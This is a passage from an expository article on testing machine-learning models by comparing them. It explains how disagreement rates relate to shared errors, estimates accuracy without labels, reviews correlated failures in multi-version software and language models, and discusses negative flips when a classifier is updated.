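Inputs on which exactly one model is wrong make up d − w of the total, because d also includes w. Each of them adds one mistake to the models' combined count. Inputs on which both models are wrong make up w + s, and each adds two mistakes. Therefore

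e₁ + e₂ = (d − w) + 2(w + s) = d + w + 2s.

In the invented example of 1,000 photographs of cars, faces and dogs, d was 5%, w was 0.5% and s was 2%. The error rates must then add up to 9.5%, which matches the models' 50 and 45 mistakes.

Neither w nor s can be negative, so e₁ + e₂ is at least d. The worse model makes at least half of those mistakes, so it errs on at least d/2 of the inputs. In the example, this guarantees an error rate of at least 2.5%, while the true rate was 5%. The result doesn't identify the worse model, and the other one might make no mistakes.

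Without labels, we can't put a useful upper limit on how often the models fail, because s could be anything up to 1 − d. Two models that agree on 95% of inputs could be wrong on all of those inputs. This is unlikely for good models, but ruling it out requires labels or an assumption.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the tightest possible limits on how often two language models both accept the same false claim. The claims come in opposed pairs, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so exactly one claim in each pair is true. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, so the frequency of such cases is a lower limit on how often they share this error. The upper limit is how often both models accept the same claim, since any claim they both accept might be the false one. In tests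 on four datasets, the typical upper limit was 71 to 94%, while the true rate was 2 to 33%.

### What labels add

A tester who knows both error rates from labelled data can use the identity to calculate the shared error. With only two classes, w is zero. Suppose e₁ = 5%, e₂ = 4% and d = 5%. Then 9% = 5% + 2s, so s = 2%. The first model alone is wrong on 3% of inputs and the second alone on 2%. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of inputs, a tenth as many.

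All three rates have to be measured on the same kind of input. Combining error rates from an easy test set with a disagreement rate from harder inputs can even make s negative.

With more than two classes, two models can both be wrong about an input and still disagree. Adding their error counts and subtracting the number of disagreements gives the number of inputs on which they made different mistakes plus twice the number on which they made the same mistake, but not either number separately. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' two models for classifying digits made 74 and 50 mistakes and disagreed on 82 images, so this sum is 42. The models therefore made the same mistake on at most 21 images and were both wrong on between 21 and 42.

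*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) reports enough figures to check the identity on real photographs. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, ResNet-50 was wrong on 25.2% and VGG-16 on 29.0%, and the two classifiers disagreed on 23.3%. If a person correctly labelled every image on which they disagreed, the error rate would be 10.7%. This is s, so the identity gives w = 54.2 − 23.3 − 21.4 = 9.5%. The guaranteed minimum error rate for the worse model, d/2, is about 12%, less than half of VGG-16's actual rate.

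The comparison exposed 58% of ResNet-50's mistakes. Having a person label the same number of randomly chosen photographs would have reduced its error rate only to 19.3%. But random selection is a weak baseline. In simulations for Bernardino and Aparicio's *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), ranking cases by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than ranking them by the uncertainty of the models' averaged prediction.

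We can bound the first model's error rate, e₁, if we have a reliable figure for the second model's, e₂, and know how often the two disagree, d. Whenever the first model is wrong, either the second is also wrong or the two disagree, so e₁ is at most e₂ + d. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so e₁ is at least d − e₂. If the second model errs on at most 2% of inputs and the models disagree on 5%, the first errs on between 3% and 7%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses a related argument to certify large models. It chooses a second model whose error rate can be bounded theoretically, such as a compressed model, and adds an allowance for how much the two disagree.

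Finding out which of two models is more accurate takes fewer labels than measuring either error rate. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs don't affect the difference between their error rates, and the tester needs to label only the disagreements. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) show that these labels are not always enough to rank models by F1, a score that rewards finding positive cases with few false positives.

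In an example based on theirs, two models judge ten cases, four of which are positive. They disagree on three cases, which model A calls positive and model B calls negative. Only one of the three is positive, so B is right on the other two and is more accurate overall. Suppose that both models also call three of the remaining seven cases positive. If all three really are positive, B has the higher F1, at 0.86 against 0.80. If only two are, A has the higher F1, at 0.60 against 0.57. The labels on the disagreements are the same in both situations, so they aren't enough to determine which model has the better F1.

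### Two training runs of the same model

Two models with the same error rate e could disagree on anything from 0 of the inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 2e, if they never err on the same input. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported in 2020 that two runs on separate training sets usually disagree on a share close to e, the middle of this range. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that this also nearly holds when both runs use the same training images. The table shows averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

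| What differed between runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

A developer could estimate a model's error rate by training it twice and measuring how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled images. The estimate tends to be too low if both copies were trained on the same images. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with such copies, the true error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

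If both models have error rate e and d = e, the identity gives w + 2s = e. With two classes, this means each model shares exactly half of its mistakes with the other. The estimate works because two runs happen to share about this much error. If they shared more, they would disagree less, and the estimate would understate their error rate.

Jiang and colleagues explain the finding through calibration, a match between stated confidence and actual frequency. Many trained copies of a two-class model are calibrated as a group if 70% of the photographs that 70% of the copies call cars really are cars, and the same holds for every other percentage. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on a photograph that 70% of the copies call a car with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. A random copy is wrong 30% of the time when such a photograph shows a car and 70% of the time when it doesn't, so its error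 rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 42%. The two rates match at every level of confidence, so they match overall. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to more classes and show that the gap between the rates can't exceed a measure of how badly calibrated the group is.

The calibration condition assumes that no mistake is shared by every copy, but shared mistakes are the errors that matter most for differential testing. For example, if every copy calls a photograph a car, calibration requires it to be a car.

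Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular in practice. To check whether the copies are calibrated on new data, a tester has to label some of it, and could use those labels to measure the error rate directly. The tester also can't assume that calibration on old data carries over to new data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test images and on a similar collection that includes pictures from ImageNet. On both sets, calibration got worse as Kirsch and Gal included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the second set.

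However, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off in the same experiment even as calibration kept getting worse, which suggests that calibration doesn't fully explain why the two are close. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) offers another possible explanation, deriving the equality from a model of how networks learn features, without assuming calibration. For a tester, the equality is still an empirical pattern that may fail on a new task.

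Agreement with the majority can also serve as an estimate of accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four vision-language models, each in different modes, on eye-test symbols pointing in various directions. For the eight combinations of model and mode, the rate of agreement with the majority was close to the accuracy. One combination agreed with the majority on 67.7% of symbols and was correct on 64.1%. This worked because the majority was usually correct. On a chart where every symbol pointed right, agreement would also have matched accuracy, but only because the models shared a tendency to answer "right".

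### When the inputs change

Testers most need to estimate error rates without labels when a model starts to receive a new kind of input. Jiang and colleagues tried their estimate on networks trained on one kind of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested on another. Disagreement was close to the error rate for many combinations. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the estimate failed for three combinations, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

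Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the change in agreement instead of assuming that disagreement equals error. Their method needs at least three models and works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled data of the old kind.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old data and on the new, unlabelled data.
3. Fit a line that predicts agreement on the new data from agreement on the old.
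4. Apply the same line to each model's old accuracy to estimate its new accuracy.

The line has the form Φ⁻¹(new rate) = a · Φ⁻¹(old rate) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. For CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog, fitting the line to the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary pictures has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 1.192, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to the models' actual accuracies gives 87.4%.

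The next table shows the average error of a refined version of the method, which also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data. "Plain agreement" treats the agreement rate as the accuracy. Both columns are in percentage points.

| New data | Baek and colleagues' method | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs in the style of CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| New photographs in the style of ImageNet | 2.06 | 6.70 |
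| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife camera pictures | 4.95 | 7.35 |

For the last two datasets, neither the agreement rates nor the accuracies lay close to a line, so the estimates were poor. A tester can see without labels that the agreement rates don't fit a line, and take that as a warning.

A good fit is less conclusive, because agreement and accuracy could still follow different lines. For example, if all the models recognise cows by the grass around them, they may agree as much as before on pictures of cows on a beach while their accuracy collapses. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither pattern holds for every change in the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies conditions that break the accuracy line for linear classifiers, including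 a classifier that gives weight to irrelevant features and a change in the data that shifts those features in a harmful direction.

The accuracy of these estimates also depends on how the models differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on large pre-trained models with light fine-tuning. When copies of one model were trained on the data in different orders, they agreed too much on new data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the resulting estimates were off by 37% of the true accuracy. Giving each copy a different random final layer reduced the error to 15%.

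With a more varied group of models, the line method beat plain agreement on nearly every dataset. Its estimates for reading-comprehension questions about Reddit posts were off by about 4%, compared with 27% for plain agreement. But it was unreliable for pre-trained models used without fine-tuning, and many people use language models this way.

Another approach looks for an upper limit on the error rate instead of an estimate. In Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 method, the tester trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the target on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The limit is the target's error rate on the old data plus the increase in disagreement from the old data to the new. The reasoning is that a perfect model would be a possible critic, and its disagreement with the target would rise by exactly as much as the target's error rate does.

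The limit is valid only if the critic disagrees at least as much as the perfect model would. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that the usual training objectives can fail to produce the strongest critic, which can make the limit too low. Their replacement objective produced a larger increase in disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

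### Predicting when drivers take over

Fridman and colleagues also tested whether disagreement predicts trouble on real roads. They compared the first version of Tesla's Autopilot with a neural network that steers using a forward-facing camera. Their data covered 420 hours of driving with Autopilot engaged and included 6,500 disengagements (about one every four minutes), in which the driver took control or Autopilot handed it back.

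Steering has no single correct answer, so the identity doesn't apply and the comparison needs a threshold. Fridman and colleagues limited both steering angles to 10 degrees either way, rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, and added up the differences over one second of video (30 frames). They counted a total above 10 as a disagreement, which means an average difference of more than about 3.3 degrees per frame.

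The second network was not fully independent of Autopilot. It learned to steer from periods when Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane, so it may have learned some of Autopilot's mistakes as correct behaviour.

In the experiment Fridman and colleagues describe, the method correctly classified 90.4% of one-second windows, half taken from disengagement periods and half from other driving. Their summary presents this accuracy rate as if the method had predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that people had judged difficult. A disengagement period ran from five seconds before the event to one second after it, so some of the correct "predictions" may have come too late. They plot misses and false alarms as a curve but give only the average of the two rates, 9.6%.

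False alarms would be much more common in ordinary driving, where disengagements are rare. The 6,500 six-second disengagement windows total about 11 of the 420 hours, or 2.6%. If misses and false alarms both occurred at a rate of 9.6%, the system would correctly flag about 10 hours of driving and falsely flag about 39. About four-fifths of the flagged time would be false alarms, which is more than five minutes in every hour of driving. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 2% would mean missing 17% of the disengagement windows, and nearly half of the flagged time would still be false alarms.

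A disengagement isn't necessarily an Autopilot error either. Fridman and colleagues treated all 6,500 disengagements as situations that a person could handle better, but a driver may also take over to leave the motorway. Autopilot may also make a mistake that the driver doesn't notice. The experiment is evidence that disagreement can help predict when control will pass from Autopilot to the driver, but it doesn't give an error rate for Autopilot.

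## When all the models agree and are wrong

Pei and colleagues assumed that independently trained networks would rarely share errors, but they did not measure how often they do. Three decades before DeepXplore, researchers had measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs, and more recent work has done the same for language models.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

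In the 1980s, some engineers recommended testing critical software by writing two versions, running both on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind this advice, that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. If that were true, one program's failure on an input would make another's failure on it neither more nor less likely.

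Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the task with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. On each test, they compared its 241 output values with those of a 28th program that had already been run on several million tests.

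Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Comparing the two could reveal the Virginia program's faults only where their wrong outputs differed. The experiment counted co-failures, in which every compared system is wrong. Some may not have been shared errors, in which the wrong answers also match.

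The programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the arithmetic has limited precision. This made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail.

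The experiment covered one small task, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* objected that some of them had misdescribed it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. Versions written by one language model may well have more in common than the students' programs did.

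### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a task that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

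P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The second term measures how much difficulty varies from input to input, and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each hard input makes half of all programs fail, and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.5%. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but the actual figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. Whenever the first program fails, the input must be hard, so the second has a 50% chance of failing too. The same calculation applies to neural networks if θ(x) is the share of possible training runs that produce a network that is wrong on x. Training networks separately doesn't prevent these shared failures, because an input such as a blurred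 photograph is still hard for each of them.

A majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program on inputs where θ(x) is above one half. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a single program is wrong with probability 60%, a majority of three with probability 65%, and a majority of 21 with probability 83%.

These are averages over random choices of programs. A particular pair may do much better, and could even have no failing inputs in common. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to versions developed by different methods and shows that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. The gain is greatest when inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

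### How correlation turns into shared errors

A tester usually has two particular models, not a random draw from a population. Let p₁ and p₂ be their error rates. Their error correlation, ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and positive if they fail together more often than that. Gorbett and colleagues, who include DeepXplore's co-author Suman Jana, use the formula

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

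The formula follows from the definition of correlation for two variables that are each 0 or 1. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to false claims that two models both accept, so every co-failure they count is also a shared error. With more than two possible answers, the formula gives the rate of co-failure, which includes cases where the models give different wrong answers.

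Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of inputs and the other on 5%, and there are only two possible answers. Of 1,000 inputs, the better model gets 50 wrong.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Better model's mistakes exposed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% | 140 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77% | 127 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% | 101 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 25% | 75 |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 50 | 0% | 50 |

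So a correlation of 0.3, which may sound modest, is enough to conceal half of the better model's mistakes.

Accuracy matters as well as correlation. Halving the correlation from 0.3 to 0.15 would reduce the number of inputs on which both models are wrong from 25 to 15. Halving both error rates instead would reduce the number to 11.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 language models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true, on subjects such as simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

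Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their answers and 9.1% when judged by one kind of probe, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes" more often than the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate; their errors were about as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). With the probes, the second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes on average.

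Pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With the same kind of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the five families contributed only one model each, and their below-average accuracy made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without those two models, the share was 8.4% both within and across families for the second kind of probe, and still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% for the first.

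A gain of one percentage point is small next to the differences between individual pairs, which shared errors on between 0.5% and 29% of the false claims. A tester therefore learns more from measuring a particular pair on labelled data than from knowing that different companies made the two models. This is consistent with the earlier results for image classifiers, where training on different data helped a lot, because language models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

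### When two models choose the same wrong answer

On multiple-choice questions, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer is the rate at which both are wrong multiplied by how often their answers match when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often these wrong answers match, using two public leaderboards. Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

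When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same answer to 99.87% of those, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of the mistakes they both made. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

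When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture, but accuracy also had a strong effect. According to the fitted results for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

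More accurate models may share fewer errors in total because they make fewer mistakes, but comparing them exposes a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. Suppose two average models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, while two better models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those. The average pair then shares errors on 12% of all questions and the better pair on 3.7%. Comparison exposes only the cases where the wrong answers differ, which are 40% of the average pair's joint mistakes and 26% of the better pair's.

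Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Scoring models by their agreement with a good pseudo-oracle has the same fault.

### Nine judges, about two independent votes

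Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

To express the overlap in the models' errors, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

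n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄),

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average error correlation between pairs of them. Here φ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. However many judges with the same average correlation join the panel, the number can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Nine models with the same error patterns but independent votes would have scored about 94%.

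All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. The other 29 were wrong. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, including these 29. On the remaining 22, their wrong answers differed, so a tester would have seen a disagreement. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one question.

Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result, and having the models reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94. Using only the best model from each family didn't help either, as those seven models provided 1.93 effective votes. In each of the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors, the two models came from different companies. One of these pairs was a Claude model and a Gemini model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60.

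People appear to be far more independent than the models. Across three collections of questions, Kohli estimates that human panels provide 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The human estimate uses ten answers drawn at random for each question, rather than answers from the same ten people throughout. The comparison also favours people, because the answer most of them chose counts as correct even when it is a mistake.

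### Why comparing pairs can't predict the whole group

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a larger group fails together. The invented counts below describe two groups of three models on 1,000 inputs, each with two possible answers.

| Inputs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 820 | 780 |
| Exactly one wrong | 60 | 180 |
| Exactly two wrong | 120 | 0 |
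| All three wrong | 0 | 40 |
| **Mistakes by each model** | **100** | **100** |
| **Both wrong, for each pair of models** | **40** | **40** |

Every model has an error rate of 10%, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.33. However, group A never fails as a whole, while group B fails on 4% of inputs. Without labels, the two groups even look the same to a tester. In both, the models agree on 820 inputs, and each model is the odd one out on 60. (The majority vote is wrong on 120 inputs in group A and on only 40 in group B, so a group that never fails as a whole can still be the worse one to vote with.)

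In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) shows that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models and measures its effect in practice. All 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen predicted the rate with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method for extending pairwise correlations to a whole group. The prediction was 2.1% using the average correlation and 2.3% using each pair's own correlation, which amounts to seven or eight problems instead of 17.

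The gap grew with the size of the group. The prediction was exact for two models, but for all 67 the actual rate was about two and a half times the prediction. A simple example explains why. Suppose every model is wrong on the same 3% of problems, and each is independently wrong on 20% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 6.9% of problems, and five are all wrong on 3.03%. Adding another 62 only lowers the rate to 3%, whereas a copula fitted to the pairs would predict a rate that keeps falling towards zero.

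The models may not have failed all 17 problems. The best of the 67 models solved only 83.6% of the benchmark, which is low given that leading models had nearly mastered it by 2025. Chen graded the answers automatically and warns that such grading is sensitive to how a program extracts the answer from the text. A wrong reference answer or a rigid grader could mark all 67 models wrong. Grading errors could change the 5.2% estimate, but not the mathematical point about pairs and groups.

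### Where shared errors come from

Questions that every model gets wrong have many different causes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. All 15 were wrong on five questions, for these likely reasons:

- In two questions the correct answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to prefer a specific option.
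- One question asked about a resolution whose text the models did not have.
- One was ambiguous.
- One concerned a point on which legal doctrine is contested.

Only the first two are clearly mistakes by the models. The third question lacked information needed to answer it, and the last two may have had more than one defensible answer. (Unclear standards can also make models disagree, as developers' written rules for model behavior sometimes do.) Two more causes appear among the questions that only one model got right. One question depended on a 2024 court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and another had a faulty answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

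Wrong labels in shared training data can hide a mistake, but a wrong label in the test can make the tester record a shared error when the models are all right. When every model is marked wrong on a question, testers should therefore check the question and its reference answer before blaming the models.

Shared training data is a likely cause, but it is hard to isolate because companies rarely publish their full training data. The missing court ruling is a clear case, since no model could have learned about a decision made after its training data ends. A shared gap like this affects models with different architectures equally.

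Whether a question comes with answer options also affects how often all the models get it wrong. Chen tested the same models on the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. With options, there was practically no question that all the models got wrong. Without them, there were ten, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five language models graded the open answers, so grading mistakes may explain part of the increase.

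Multiple-choice options make co-failures rarer but matching wrong answers more common. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so in a large group at least one model is nearly always right. But two models that guess wrongly will pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. Lucky guesses and accidental matches are both rare on open questions, so in some of the ten co-failures on those questions, the models may have given different wrong answers.

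The order of multiple-choice options can produce false agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an experiment that asked a model each question 50 times. On science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers were the same, its most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. Shuffling the options showed that part of this consistency came from the answer's position rather than its content. In a smaller comparison, GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though this was unclear for the largest models.

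### Finding errors that comparison misses

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers study how duplicate parts fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. A tester can similarly add a model that is likely to lack a suspected weakness. For example, if the other digit classifiers have seen only American handwriting, the tester can add one trained on European handwriting. This helps with weaknesses the tester can anticipate. The other approaches below look for shared errors without depending on one of the models being right.

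**Known relations between inputs and outputs.** A rule that two answers must satisfy, such as the earlier one about eyebrows and glasses, can also expose errors that models share. Adding a bar to a handwritten 7, for instance, shouldn't change which digit it is. Suppose two classifiers both read a plain figure as a 7 and the same figure with a bar as a 4. They agree on both pictures, but their answers break the rule, so they share an error on at least one picture. Similarly, shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question shouldn't change which option a model chooses.

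The tester has to think of the relation, though, and as with a single model, a mistake that doesn't break it stays hidden.

**Complementary claims.** Gorbett and colleagues' lower limit on shared errors, described earlier, uses a relation of this kind. If two models both accept a pair of opposed claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the method proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the method can't detect the shared error.

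A model that accepts the false claim in a pair and rejects the true one is consistent, so its answers can't be told apart from correct ones without labels. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the method proved 30 to 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently would make the method less useful, because nearly all the model's remaining mistakes would be ones the method can't detect. The pairs also have to be sound, because if a badly written pair contains two true claims, a model that accepts both has made no mistake.

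The most general remedy is to have people label some of the inputs on which the models agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, two models agreed on 950 and were both wrong on 20 of those. A random sample of 100 of those 950 would contain about two shared errors on average, but would have an 11% chance of containing none.

If a random sample of n agreed cases contains no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate among all the agreed cases is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 labels, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. This requires no assumption about correlation, and the sample can cover any number of models at once. Chen uses the same kind of calculation to estimate how often a whole group fails.

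Labelling cases where the models agree is a slow way to find individual faults. In Kohli's study, the panel's answer was wrong on 9% of the unanimous questions but on 37% of those where the models disagreed. A tester who mainly wants examples to fix should label disagreements first, but also needs to label some cases where the models agree, to find the errors that comparing models misses.

The labels have to come from a source that doesn't share the models' errors. Using another language model to check the cases where the models agree may save money, but that model is likely to approve many of the mistakes the tester is looking for. People can also share misconceptions, so where possible they should check the answers against a measurement or a primary source, such as the text of a law.

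A program can help the tester decide which agreed cases to label. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of two models to pick out false claims that both had accepted. On most of the datasets, 31 to 48% of the claims in the top tenth of its ranking were false, compared with 5 to 18% of randomly chosen ones. Guessing would rank a false claim above a true one 50% of the time; the detector did so 82% of the time on the kind of data it had learned from, but only 64 to 66% on new datasets. Cases chosen this way are not a random sample, so the tester still needs a separate random sample to estimate how often agreed answers are wrong.

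For the most dangerous uses, no practical sample is large enough. By the same calculation, showing that shared errors affect fewer than one in a million of the cases where the models agree would take three million labeled cases with no shared errors among them. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

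## Finding what a new version of a classifier broke

When developers update a model, they can use the old version as a pseudo-oracle because it does the same task, accepts the same inputs and has already been in use. They want to find negative flips, which are inputs that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. The opposite change, from wrong to right, is a positive flip. If both versions run on the same inputs, every negative flip among those inputs shows up as a disagreement. Shared errors limit every other kind of comparison, but they matter much less here because the old version already made them.

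### How better accuracy hides new mistakes

Suppose an old and a new version classify the same 10,000 labelled images.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **9,200** | **800** | **10,000** |

Accuracy on 10,000 test images rises from 90% to 92%, a net gain of 200 images. The new version corrects 500 of the old version's mistakes, but 300 of its own 800 mistakes are on images the old version classified correctly. The two accuracy figures alone would fit anything from 200 corrections and no new mistakes to 1,000 corrections and 800 new mistakes.

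The 300 losses give different rates depending on which images are counted in the denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all the images, which gives a negative flip rate of 3.0%. Dividing by the 9,000 images that the old version got right gives 3.3%, the chance that the new version gets one of those images wrong. For the same number of losses, the gap widens as the old version's accuracy falls. If the old version had been right on only half the images, the 300 losses would be 3% of all images and 6% of those it got right.

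Neither rate is a fair way to compare updates of very different accuracy, since a model that makes few mistakes can't have many negative flips. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative rate:

relative rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − e_old) · e_new),

where e_old and e_new are the two versions' error rates. The denominator is the negative flip rate we would expect if the versions' mistakes were independent. Here it is 0.9 × 0.08 = 7.2%, so the relative rate is 3.0/7.2, or 42%.

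Negative flips are common in real models. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other causes errors on 5.2% of the images, all of which the first copy classified correctly, without improving overall accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

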